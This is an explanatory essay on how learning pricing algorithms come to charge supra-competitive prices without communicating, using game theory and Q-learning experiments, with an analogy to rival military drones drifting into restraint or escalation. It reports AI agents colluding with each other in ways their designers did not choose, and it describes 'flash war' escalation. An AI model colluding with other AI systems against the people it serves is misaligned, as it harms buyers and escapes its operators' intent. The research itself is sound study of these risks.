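# Tacit collusion among learning pricing algorithms and what it implies for learning military agents

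## Background: tacit collusion, repeated games and learning agents

Tacit collusion occurs when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Pricing programs that learn by trial and error can do this without being instructed to, at least in simulated markets. A related question is whether opposing military programs that learn could settle into lasting restraint, or lasting escalation, that neither side's designers chose.

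Suppose two rival states each fly a patrol drone along the same disputed stretch of coast. Each drone's software adjusts its behaviour according to how past encounters went. In any one encounter, a drone can keep its distance or push in close and force the other off its route. The drones meet thousands of times, but they have no radio link with each other, and nobody on either side has written a rule for these encounters. After a year, the drones might have settled into a stable pattern that their engineers may not have expected. If both routinely keep their distance, the pattern is a restraining equilibrium, in which both sides hold back. If both push in every time, harder than before, it is an escalatory equilibrium, in which both sides keep attacking or raising the level of force.

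Tacit collusion involves no conspiracy. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, Bichler and colleagues (2025) quote the OECD's description of it, in which each participant decides its own profit-maximising strategy independently of its competitors. They use "algorithmic collusion" for the case where learning algorithms produce such an outcome without being programmed to. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), a study of pricing algorithms, collusion legally requires an agreement between several parties, so tacit coordination without communication is generally lawful.

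### One encounter and many

Game theory describes a choice like the drones' by listing each side's payoff for each combination of moves. Suppose one encounter has the following payoffs, with drone A's first and drone B's second.

| | B holds back | B pushes in |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A pushes in** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists call holding back "cooperating" and pushing in "defecting". The numbers stand for whatever the designers reward, for example area observed minus damage taken.

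If the drones meet only once, they play a one-shot game. If B holds back, A gets 3 for holding back and 5 for pushing in. If B pushes in, A gets 0 for holding back and 1 for pushing in. A gets more by pushing in whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both push in and get 1 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Both would do better by holding back and getting 3 each, but that is not an equilibrium, because either drone could gain 2 by switching. Two shops are in the same position if "hold back" means keeping the price high and "push in" means undercutting. The competitive price then corresponds to the payoff of 1.

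A repeated game is the same contest played over and over, so that today's move can affect later ones. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much an agent values the next period's reward relative to this period's. A steady payoff of x per period is worth x + δx + δ²x + … = x/(1 − δ). δ can also represent the probability that the game continues for another period.

Now let both drones follow this plan: hold back until the other side pushes in, then push in for ever after. Holding back throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ). A drone that breaks the pattern collects 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

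3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

and that works out to δ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9 the comparison is 30 against 14, so a single surprise attack is a poor bargain. With δ = 0.3 it is about 4.3 against 5.4, and the restraint collapses. Plans like this are reward-punishment schemes: strategies that make deviation unprofitable by answering it with retaliation.

Restraint is only one of the outcomes that repetition allows. If B pushes in every time regardless, A's best reply is to do the same, so permanent hostility remains an equilibrium however patient the drones are. Copying the other side's last move can also support restraint, but the drones must be more patient (δ of at least 2/3) because the punishment is shorter. Or the drones could take turns, with A pushing in on odd days and B on even days, each averaging about 2.5. A threat of permanent hostility can sustain that arrangement once δ reaches 1/4.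 Lopsided bargains work too, because the disadvantaged side can still average more than the 1 it would get from permanent hostility. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. For this game, it means roughly that any pair of average payoffs that the table can produce, and that gives each side more than 1, can be an equilibrium outcome if δ is close enough to 1.

The informal reason is that a move is worth its immediate payoff plus the value of what follows, and what follows depends on the players' plans. There are many sets of plans in which each plan is a best response to the others, and the payoffs alone do not determine which set the players will follow. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists this multiplicity of equilibria as a possible cause of conflict, since each party can be acting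 sensibly under a different one. For example, a drone built for turn-taking would look like an aggressor to one built to retaliate forever after a single defection.

This depends on two conditions. First, the future has to be open-ended. If both sides know which encounter is the last, each does best to push in there. No threat of later retaliation then protects the encounter before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier encounter, back to the first day. Second, both sides have to care about the future. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay describe short-sighted rivals as a source of fragility in classic models of collusion. When all firms set prices simultaneously, a firm cannot profitably price above the competitive level if its rivals maximise only short-run profit.

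### Learning from reward

So far the drones have had the payoff table and a plan, but a learning agent typically starts with neither. It keeps an estimate of what each action is worth. After it acts and receives a reward, it moves the estimate for that action a little towards the reward. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it explores, taking an action at random to find out what it yields. Q-learning, the rule used in many of the pricing experiments, is a version of this that keeps separate estimates for each situation and includes the discounted value of future rewards.

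Suppose both drones are in the habit of holding back, and A pushes in once as an experiment and receives 5. If A's software counts only the immediate reward, its estimate for pushing in rises above 3 and A starts doing it regularly. B now gets 0 for holding back, learns that pushing in yields 1, and both end up at the one-shot equilibrium. But suppose A's software tracks what happened last time and gives weight to later rewards, while B's software answers intrusions with intrusions. The poor payoffs that follow A's experiment then lower its estimate for pushing in, and the habit of restraint may survive, although nobody has programmed a threat. Economists dispute whether learners that keep prices high really work this way, partly because the same result also appears in settings where it should be harder to get. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) reviews work by Banchio and Mantegazza on learners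 that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without conditioning on what the opponent has done.

Theory is difficult here because both drones are learning at once. A single agent using Q-learning in a fixed environment reaches the best policy under modest conditions. Hammond and colleagues point out that with several learners the same rule can cycle and never settle, because each agent's environment includes the other agents, which keep changing.

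### Following a rule and adapting

A program can react to its rival without learning anything. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) uses "learning algorithm" broadly, for any strategy that chooses each move from data on previous rounds. That would include a program that always copies its rival's last move. Hammond and colleagues draw a sharper distinction, which is more useful here. Non-adaptive agents have fixed strategies, though their actions and the state of the world change over time. Adaptive agents also change their strategies, using a learning algorithm with settings such as a learning rate.

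Fixed pricing rules can still produce absurd results. Chiodo and Müller (2025), in *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, retell the case of two Amazon booksellers who in 2011 automated their prices for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the next cheapest offer. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the cheapest, presumably because that seller did not own a copy and meant to buy one to fill any order. Each daily cycle multiplied the price by about 1.266 (0.9963 × 1.270589), until it peaked at $23,698,655.93. This was not collusion in the economist's sense, because neither seller could profit from the high price and neither program would have changed its multiplier in response to it.

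The adaptation can also come from people. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review of the field, describes how firms can drift into collusion without deciding to, by repeatedly adjusting simple pricing programs to market conditions that those programs helped create. By the same reasoning, a drone whose software never changes in flight but is updated after every month of patrols counts as a learning agent over the long run.

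### From the flash crash to the "flash war"

The worry about interacting military algorithms came from a stock-market episode. Within 36 minutes on 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their findings that September in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). Markets were already nervous about European debt, as CNNMoney (2010) reported, when a large investor used a program to sell E-Minis, contracts that track the future value of the S&P 500 index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program was set to keep its orders at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders,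 whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, absorbed the first contracts and then passed them rapidly back and forth. That trading added to the volume, and under the program's rule, higher volume meant faster selling.

Researchers still dispute the causes. US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and Hammond and colleagues cite work concluding that the fast programs made the crash worse but did not cause it. The crash still became the standard warning for autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre drew the lesson that competitors do not share their algorithms and so cannot foresee how these will interact. He also noted the main difference between markets and war, which is that a stock exchange can halt trading through "circuit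 breakers" when prices move too fast, while in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". In Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre wrote of a "flash war", and the phrase caught on among officers. Three officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), opened an article in the US military journal *PRISM* with a fictional limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China that nobody afterwards could explain. Scharre repeated the warning in a more recent interview with Luisa Rodriguez.

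In a later version, *Preventing a flash war*, written for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton compare escalation to defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A system built to win the battle may escalate because that is the best immediate move. They propose a treaty under which all sides' systems would scale back offensive action once some measure of escalation (the number of combatants, fronts or kinds of weapon) passed a threshold. But the one-shot game is a questionable model for forces that face each other for years, because repetition is what makes restraint possible in the payoff table above.

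Evidence for flash wars is slight. In a war game that RAND, a US research organisation, reported in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, but RAND presents the study as exploratory. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) objected in *Algorithmic Stability* that nobody had tested such claims. In 2023 they ran two crisis games with 29 experienced national security professionals and told only some of them how far the rival state had adopted AI. The players' opening strategies did not differ significantly, but with so few players this is weak evidence of no effect. A bigger limitation is that the experimenters scripted the rival's moves in advance, so the games did not test how two algorithms interact.

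The flash crash and the flash war both involve fast programs following rules. The selling program of 2010 finished its sale within 20 minutes, and its 9 per cent rule did not change in that time. The two drones raise a slower problem, in which the rules change over thousands of encounters and the result may look calm. A circuit breaker would do little about this problem. It gives people time to step in before the next move in a runaway exchange, but it leaves a learner's estimates unchanged, so the old pattern can resume when the pause ends. The two problems overlap somewhat, since trading programs range from simple triggers to adaptive ones, as Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues (2019) observe in *Machine behaviour*.

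### Who has set collusion and escalation side by side

Rahwan and colleagues proposed a new science of how machines behave. Their chart of its open questions includes whether competitors' pricing algorithms collude, under "markets", and whether autonomous weapons respect proportionality, in a separate box under "kinetics". The question about weapons concerns the conduct of a single weapon rather than what happens between opposing ones.

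Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. They define conflict as any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests where one side could gain without making the other worse off. In the payoff table, only the outcome where both push in, at 1 each, fits that definition. Collusion is cooperation that the rest of us do not want, so the outcome of 3 each is collusion between two shops, because buyers pay for it, but a success between two drones. The survey covers pricing algorithms under collusion and military systems under conflict, where its main evidence is an experiment with language models playing rival nations. It discusses markets and military systems together under "destabilising dynamics", using the flash crash to introduce feedback loops that can also produce military conflicts. It does not use the pricing experiments in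 its discussion of military systems, and Hammond and colleagues say that most work on such dynamics has so far used small, abstract games and simple learners.

Chiodo and Müller discuss pricing bots, the flash crash and military escalation in one paper, but they use military escalation as the familiar case before turning to everyday systems whose interactions are harder to see. They distinguish "collision" from collusion, which they describe as algorithms intentionally colluding to break rules, a definition that excludes tacit collusion. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) examine tacit collusion among learning agents, using electricity markets as their example. Their other detailed scenario is about social welfare. They name Hammond and colleagues' survey as the closest study to their own.

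## How Q-learning agents come to charge high prices

Most of the pricing experiments build on one article, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In its experiment, two copies of a simple learning program competed in a simulated market. Each program tried only to earn as much as possible, and the two could not communicate, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) still describes this kind of market as the standard benchmark. The experiment uses a few short formulas, so a reader can check many of its numbers by hand.

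### The market

Two firms, A and B, sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. In every period both firms set a price at the same moment, and each shopper then buys from A, buys from B or buys nothing. Each of these options has a weight. A product at price p has the weight e^((2 − p)/0.25), where 2 stands for the product's quality and 0.25 for how different shoppers find the two products. Buying nothing has a weight of 1. An option's share of the shoppers is its weight divided by the sum of all three weights, so firm A sells

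q_A = e^((2 − p_A)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p_A)/0.25) + e^((2 − p_B)/0.25) + 1]

and earns (p_A − 1) × q_A. Economists call this logit demand and often use it in studies of real industries.

Suppose both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.925, which a single owner of both would choose. Each product has a weight of e^0.3, or about 1.35, and a share of 1.35/3.70 = 0.365. Each firm earns 0.925 × 0.365, or about 0.337. About 27 per cent of shoppers buy nothing.

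Now A alone cuts its price to 1.66, its most profitable reply. A's weight rises to 3.90 and its share to 0.624, so it earns 0.66 × 0.624 = 0.412, while B's profit drops to 0.200. B has the same incentive to cut. If both firms charge 1.66, either can gain by cutting again, to about 1.55. Undercutting stops being profitable only when both charge 1.473, the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, where each earns 0.223. This table gives A's profit at each combination of the three prices.

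| | B charges 1.925 | B charges 1.66 | B charges 1.473 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A charges 1.925** | 0.337 | 0.200 | 0.118 |
| **A charges 1.66** | 0.412 | 0.292 | 0.196 |
| **A charges 1.473** | 0.368 | 0.297 | 0.223 |

Any two of these prices form a prisoner's dilemma. At prices of 1.925 and 1.473, for example, a firm earns 0.368 by undercutting its rival, 0.337 if both charge the high price, 0.223 if both charge the low price and 0.118 if its rival undercuts it. The drones' payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 have the same order.

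Repetition can make the high price sustainable here too. Suppose the firms follow the drones' plan of permanent retaliation, with 1.925 as the high price and 1.473 as the punishment. Staying high is worth 0.337/(1 − δ). Cutting to 1.66 brings in 0.412 once and 0.223 per period from then on, which is worth 0.412 + 0.223δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that staying high is at least as good when

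0.337 ≥ 0.412 − 0.189δ,

which works out to a δ of about 0.4 or more. Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold. They set δ at 0.95 in their main experiment, where staying high is worth about 6.75 and cutting about 4.65. High prices were therefore available as an equilibrium from the start, and the experiment tested whether two learners would find one.

### The learning rule

Neither program contained the demand formula or the concept of a competitive price. Each could choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97, a range that starts slightly below the competitive price and ends slightly above the monopoly price. Each had a one-period memory, so it could respond only to the two prices of the previous period, which gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Each program stored a table with a row for each situation and a column for each price, 3,375 cells in all. Each cell held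 an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of charging that price in that situation.

After every period the program corrects one cell, the one for the situation it was in and the price it chose:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × highest Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α, which is 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence. The term in brackets adds the profit just earned to the discounted value of continuing from the situation the two prices have created.

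The cells do not start at zero. Each starts at the value of charging its price for ever against a rival that picks prices at random. For a price of 1.66, the average profit against such a rival is about 0.308 per period, and 0.308/(1 − 0.95) gives 6.15. The highest starting value in each row is 6.28, for a price of 1.58. Suppose that both firms charged 1.93 in the last period (the nearest available price to 1.925), and that A now happens to try 1.66 while B stays at 1.93. A earns 0.414. The best cell in the next situation still holds 6.28, so A's estimate for this undercut becomes

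0.85 × 6.15 + 0.15 × (0.414 + 0.95 × 6.28) = 5.23 + 0.96 = 6.19.

Undercutting now looks slightly better to A. In the rule, B's price matters only because it affects A's profit and helps determine A's next situation. The rule doesn't model B as a competitor with its own aims.

The immediate profit in the brackets is only 0.414, against nearly 6 for the future, so a small drop in the future term can outweigh the gain from a cut. Suppose that much later both programs charge 1.93, and that the estimate for staying there has reached 6.75, the value of earning 0.337 for ever. With repeated tries, the estimate for cutting to 1.66 moves towards 0.414 + 0.95V, where V is the best value available after a cut. This stays below 6.75 as long as V is below 6.67. V therefore needs to be only a little over 1 per cent below 6.75 for the high price to keep the top estimate in its row. A rival that responds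 to low prices with low prices could easily reduce V by that much.

### From random prices to a settled pair

In each period a program explores with probability ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods so far and β sets how fast exploration fades. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so every choice is random at first, and the random share falls to 67 per cent after 100,000 periods, 14 per cent after 500,000 and 2 per cent after a million. Under this schedule, random choices alone visit each cell about 20 times, which is enough to reduce the weight of its arbitrary starting value to about 3 per cent.

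High prices can hardly take hold while exploration dominates. A rival that prices at random does not react to anything, so an agent's best policy is to charge 1.58 in every situation. To study the effect of declining exploration, *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduces the market to two prices, 1.473 and 1.925. With a one-period memory, this leaves only 16 strategies, few enough to check every pair. While the agents explore more than about 52 per cent of the time, the only equilibrium among these strategies is for both always to charge the low price. Below that level, a second equilibrium appears, the plan of permanent retaliation. Below about 29 per cent, a third appears, known as win-stay, lose-shift, in which an agent charges the high price if the two prices matched in the last period and the low price if they differed. After a single price cut, both agents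 therefore charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one.

Moving from mutual low prices to win-stay, lose-shift takes luck. Both programs first have to explore and pick the high price in the same period. The probability of this is ε²/4, which is about 2 per cent when ε is 0.29 and falls quickly as ε declines. Both then have to choose the high price again, often enough for its estimate to overtake the estimate for the low price in both tables at about the same time. If only one program switches, it earns 0.118 while its rival earns 0.368, and its estimate for the high price falls again. In 1,000 runs, both programs ended in win-stay, lose-shift 41 per cent of the time. Both ended in permanent retaliation in 2.4 per cent of runs and in mutual low pricing in 3.6 per cent. About 53 per cent ended in pairs of strategies that were not equilibria, though some of these may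 also produce high prices.

With 15 prices, the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can list the equilibria in the same way. Den Boer and colleagues argue that learning is slow there for the same two reasons: exploration has to fade far enough, and then a run of coincidences has to occur before exploration disappears. On average, however, the rise is gradual. Calvano and colleagues found that, long before their programs had finished learning, the programs began to earn more than they would have by pricing competitively with the same amount of exploration.

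Two such learners may never settle, so the researchers ended a session once each program's preferred price in each of the 225 situations had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row. If that never happened, they stopped after a billion periods. Nearly all sessions did settle by this measure, after about 400,000 to several million periods, depending on how long the programs explored.

### What the agents earned

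Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain,

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 at the one-shot equilibrium and 1 at full monopoly. In the main experiment, a set of 1,000 sessions, the average was 0.85. Each firm therefore earned about 0.223 + 0.85 × 0.115 = 0.320 per period, some 44 per cent more than under competition.

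Two firms that both charge about 1.77 would earn the same. That price is only about two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, because profits change little near the monopoly price. The collusion index, which applies the same formula to prices, is therefore lower than the profit gain for the same behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (October 2026) reproduced the high prices in their audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, with an average index of 0.67, but they dispute that punishment sustains them.

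The result holds across a wide range of settings. Calvano and colleagues combined 100 learning rates between 0.025 and 0.25 with 100 speeds at which exploration fades, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. The average profit gain stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across these combinations. It tended to be highest when the programs learned slowly and explored for a long time, but learning too slowly or exploring for too long lowered it again.

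Although the two programs were identical and the market was symmetric, they ended up charging the same constant price in only 28 per cent of the main sessions. In another 37 per cent the prices were constant but unequal, so one firm did better than the other only because of the history of that session. The remaining sessions ended in repeating price cycles, mostly two periods long.

To test how well the programs were playing, the researchers switched off further learning and computed the best possible reply to each program's fixed policy. In about half of the main sessions, each program was already playing a best reply to the other along the path that prices actually took, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. This share ranged from 67 per cent for constant prices to under 3 per cent for cycles of three or more periods. Across all sessions, the average shortfall from the best reply was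 only 0.2 per cent. The programs very rarely played best replies in all 225 situations, including the many that they no longer visited. This matters for how far the high prices can count as a strategy, because a threat against price cuts would apply in exactly those unvisited situations.

### Taking away foresight and memory

Q-learning agents had already produced high prices in simulations before 2020. In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model*, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) studied a repeated game in which firms choose how much to produce and the market price depends on their total output. The agents produced less than the one-shot equilibrium quantity, which kept the price up. Waltman and Kaymak described Q-learning as one of the few learning models that can explain collusive behaviour where firms have no means of punishment or explicit communication.

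Calvano and colleagues took this as a warning sign. Waltman and Kaymak had found even larger cuts in output among agents that had no memory and counted only current profit. Agents without memory cannot retaliate, because their choices cannot depend on what rivals did before. Retaliation also cannot deter an agent that gives future profits no weight (δ = 0). High prices among such agents look more like a failure to learn than like collusion, which most economists think requires a reward-punishment scheme.

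So they ran their own market under the same restrictions. Without memory, the programs made only modest profit gains, slightly more than the coarse price list alone would produce. Shortening the agents' horizon had a similar effect. The profit gain declined smoothly as δ fell from 0.95, and was 16 per cent when δ was 0.35, a little below the threshold of 0.4 derived above. Even 16 per cent overstates the coordination, because the competitive price of 1.473 is not among the 15 available prices, and two firms that round it up to the next one, 1.51, already have a profit gain of 12 per cent.

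The gain did not follow theory perfectly. It began to fall well before δ reached 0.4, and it rose slightly again when δ fell below 0.35, although shorter-sighted agents should have found it harder to keep prices up. Calvano and colleagues believe this happens because δ also affects the speed of learning. In the update rule, the weight of the latest profit relative to everything learned before is roughly α(1 − δ). A lower δ therefore makes the program react more strongly to recent events, which can disrupt learning when the rival is still exploring.

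These tests are evidence against the simplest sceptical explanation, that the programs price high in this market whatever their circumstances. They do not show what the programs learned to do with their memory and foresight. To find out, the researchers waited until both programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price and observed how the other responded.

### Alternating moves and a replication

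Real sellers seldom change their prices at exactly the same instant. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, therefore had two Q-learning programs take turns, with each price staying in force for two periods. The products in this market are identical, so the cheaper firm gets all the customers. In one version the programs had only seven prices to choose from, 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. Because a firm earns profit in both periods before it can move again, Klein adjusted the update rule:

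new estimate = profit now + δ × profit next period + δ² × highest Q at the next turn

In this set-up, a program's situation is only its rival's current price. It does not need to store past prices, so the table is much smaller.

With few prices available, the programs often settled on high prices that were equilibria, and Klein found that reward-punishment strategies supported them. With more prices, the programs increasingly fell into Edgeworth cycles, in which they undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price and the undercutting began again. These cycles were generally not equilibria, but they still kept the average price above the competitive level.

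Calvano and colleagues question this set-up because it ties a firm to its price for two periods, although software can change prices very quickly, and because the commitment may itself help the firms coordinate. But the two designs depart from reality in different ways, and both produce high prices.

Schildknecht (2026), in *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, repeated the original experiment by translating Calvano and colleagues' published code from Fortran into Python. The new version also produced profit gains of 70 to 90 per cent, and price wars followed by a return to high prices, so an error in the original program is unlikely to explain the result. Because the translation uses the same model, it does not show whether that model resembles a real market.

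### How long the learning takes

At the midpoint of the grid, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle. A computer runs a session in seconds, but a firm that learned in a live market would have to wait for customers to respond to each price. If each response takes an hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years.

Part of the delay arises because Q-learning updates only one cell per period and learns nothing about similar prices from that update. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a more modern algorithm in the same market. It uses neural networks, so one observation also changes its estimates for similar prices, and it explores more where its estimates are less certain. Pairs of these algorithms could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years at one period per hour. In 36 per cent of the simulations, learned punishments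 also made one-period price cuts unprofitable.

The long learning time casts some doubt on the profit gain as a measure, because the profit gain counts only what the firms earn after they have settled. Den Boer and colleagues argue that researchers should judge the programs by what the firms want, the discounted stream of profit from the first period onwards. With δ = 0.95, a profit 100 periods away is worth 0.6 per cent of the same profit today, and one 850,000 periods away is worth practically nothing. By that standard, the high prices arrive far too late to matter to the firm that bought the program. The objection has force, but the model's discount factor is also unrealistic if periods are short. At one period per hour, δ = 0.95 would mean that a firm values tomorrow's profit at 29 per cent of today's, and no real firm is so impatient. Frick avoids the problem by having the programs maximise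 average profit, with no discount factor.

Firms could also train their programs in simulation before using them. Calvano and colleagues expect this to help less with pricing than with board games such as Go, because agents that learned to coordinate with one partner do much worse with another. At ten encounters a day, the two patrol drones would need more than 230 years to meet 850,000 times, so learning this slow would have to happen in simulation, against a stand-in for the real opponent.

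## What keeps the high price in place

Once the two programs in the simulated market have settled on high prices, either could earn more in the next period by undercutting the other, but neither does. Economists disagree about why. The programs may have learned to retaliate, so that a price cut does not pay. Their experience may be so closely matched that neither ever estimates that undercutting would pay. Or there may be a profitable way to undercut that neither program ever tries. These explanations lead to different predictions. For example, a program that has learned to retaliate should also retaliate against a new rival, while high prices that depend on shared experience should collapse when the two programs are separated.

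### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether their programs had learned to retaliate. They let each pair settle on its long-run prices, then forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most against the rival's current price. The rival kept following its learned policy, and from the next period the forced program did too. The researchers ran this test on all 1,000 sessions of the main experiment.

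The rival responded by cutting its own price. When a pair had settled on 1.78, the most frequent common price, the rival dropped its price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, and most price wars ended after 5 to 7 periods. The program forced to cut its price lost 3 to 4 per cent of its discounted profit on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases.

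Permanent retaliation never appeared. Calvano and colleagues explain that it could hardly survive the learning phase, because sooner or later one program would try a low price at random, and both would then be stuck at low prices until they happened to experiment together in a way that freed them. The learned pattern is closer to what economists call a stick-and-carrot strategy, a short price war followed by a return to cooperation, but it is milder than the textbook version and prices recover gradually.

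Calvano and colleagues regard this as genuine collusion, and they have further evidence. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further in the next period before recovering. The forced program did so even though its rival's last price was still high. A system that mechanically returned to its resting point would have no obvious reason to move further away first, whereas punishment would produce this pattern. Harsher responses were also associated with higher profit gains across the range of learning settings, with a correlation of 0.76. And most of the profit gain disappears when the programs lose the memory or foresight that retaliation requires.

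The forced cut shows that a one-period undercut reduces the profit of the program that makes it. It is harder to tell whether the programs keep their prices high for that reason, and whether a better-designed deviation would be profitable.

### How a pair could learn to retaliate

In the simplified market of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learners arrived at win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov), the strategy that den Boer and colleagues often found in their two-price market.

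Pavlov answers a price cut with only one period of low prices, so it deters only when the payoffs are right. A program that undercuts gains the difference between the undercutting profit and the shared high-price profit. One period later it loses the difference between the high-price profit and the low-price profit. Undercutting therefore fails to pay when

δ > (undercutting profit − high-price profit) / (high-price profit − low-price profit).

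In the two-price market, Pavlov can sustain the high price if the discount factor δ is at least (0.368 − 0.337)/(0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.27, which even fairly impatient firms would satisfy. For the two patrol drones, the minimum is (5 − 3)/(3 − 1) = 1, so Pavlov cannot sustain restraint at any δ below 1. Permanent retaliation can sustain it when δ is at least 1/2.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that Q-learners with a one-period memory can reach Pavlov even if they start out always defecting. Calvano is one of the paper's four authors. The proof is easiest to follow without exploration, using the profits of the two-price market and δ = 0.95:

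1. Both programs begin by charging the low price in every situation. Each period earns 0.223, so the estimate for staying low sinks towards 0.223/0.05 = 4.46. If the untested estimate for switching to the high price started above 4.46, the sinking estimate eventually falls below it, and both programs switch.
2. After a period of high prices, both programs still prefer the low price, so they alternate between high and low. Alternating pulls the estimate for going back to the low price down towards 5.57. If the estimate for staying at the high price started above 5.57, it eventually becomes the larger of the two.
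3. Both programs now stay at the high price, and the estimate for doing so moves towards 6.75, the value of earning the high-price profit for ever.

The starting estimates must therefore be optimistic, within limits. The estimate for switching up must start between 4.46 and 5.57, and the estimate for staying up between 5.57 and 6.75. The discount factor must also exceed the threshold given above, and the game must start from mutual defection. With exploration, the theorem applies to small exploration and learning rates, and the result is, with high probability, either Pavlov or the alternating pattern of step 2. When Bertrand and colleagues set exploration at 20 per cent in simulations, cooperation vanished. They also trained a small neural network, first against a random opponent and then against itself, and it reached Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations.

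The proof's main limitation is that both players share one table of estimates. Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations in which players with separate tables still cooperate most of the time, but they have no proof for that case. Without exploration, two players with one table always make the same move. This drives them to the high price, but it also means they never experience a one-sided price cut. The instruction to charge the low price after such a cut is left over from the starting policy. The proof therefore shows how a pair can end up with a strategy that includes retaliation, but not that they learned it by experiencing retaliation.

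### Learners that move together

Suppose the two patrol drones run identical software with no random element. Each tries both actions once, in the same order, and from then on picks whichever has the higher average score. Both hold back in the first encounter and score 3 each, then both push in during the second and score 1 each. Holding back now has the higher average for both drones, so they hold back in every later encounter.

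The two drones always make the same move, so neither ever receives the 5 for pushing in alone or the 0 for holding back alone. Each therefore wrongly estimates that pushing in earns less than holding back, although it would earn 5 at any time if only one of them did it. The drones can keep holding back without remembering each other's moves, making threats, or even representing that another drone exists.

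In the simplest form of coupling, two learners' estimates move together because they learn from the same joint experience. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan prove that this coupling occurs in every prisoner's dilemma when both players use the same deterministic "bandit" algorithm, a learner that records only its own actions and rewards.

The example seems to depend on perfect symmetry, so suppose drone A starts by holding back and drone B by pushing in. A gets 0 and B gets 5. They swap in the second encounter, after which both average 5 for pushing in and 0 for holding back. Both push in from then on, and their average for pushing in falls to 1 + 4/n after n attempts. If the software never tries holding back again, the drones stay hostile.

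Many bandit algorithms do go back to neglected actions, however. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms add a bonus to each action's average payoff, and the bonus is larger for actions the agent has rarely tried. The two drones now have the same record, so they try holding back again at the same moment. Each gets 3, which raises its average for holding back from 0 to 1.5. Once they have pushed in more than eight times, that average is higher than the one for pushing in, and both drones begin to favor holding back.

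Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan prove a result of this kind for algorithms that differ only in how they break ties. They also simulated larger differences. Both players still ended up preferring the high price in 41.3 per cent of 73,000 games when their exploration settings differed, and in 37.7 per cent of 71,000 games when one player started up to 99 rounds before the other.

A short calculation shows how much matching is necessary. Let h be the share of A's holding-back encounters in which B also held back, and let p be the share of A's pushing-in encounters in which B also pushed in. A's average for holding back is 3h, and its average for pushing in is 5(1 − p) + p = 5 − 4p. Holding back looks better when

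3h + 4p > 5.

When the drones move in lockstep, h and p are both 1, so the left side is 7. If B's moves are unrelated to A's, B holds back equally often whatever A does, so p = 1 − h. The left side is then 4 − h, which never exceeds 5, so A always learns from its experience that pushing in gives better results.

*The Illusion of Collusion* shows that, whatever the payoffs, two players cannot both come to prefer the high price unless their moves are positively correlated. Two bandit algorithms that each keep exploring at random at a constant rate therefore end up competing. If exploration fades out, early rounds in which both happen to choose the same price can have a lasting effect, and the same pair of algorithms may end up either colluding or competing.

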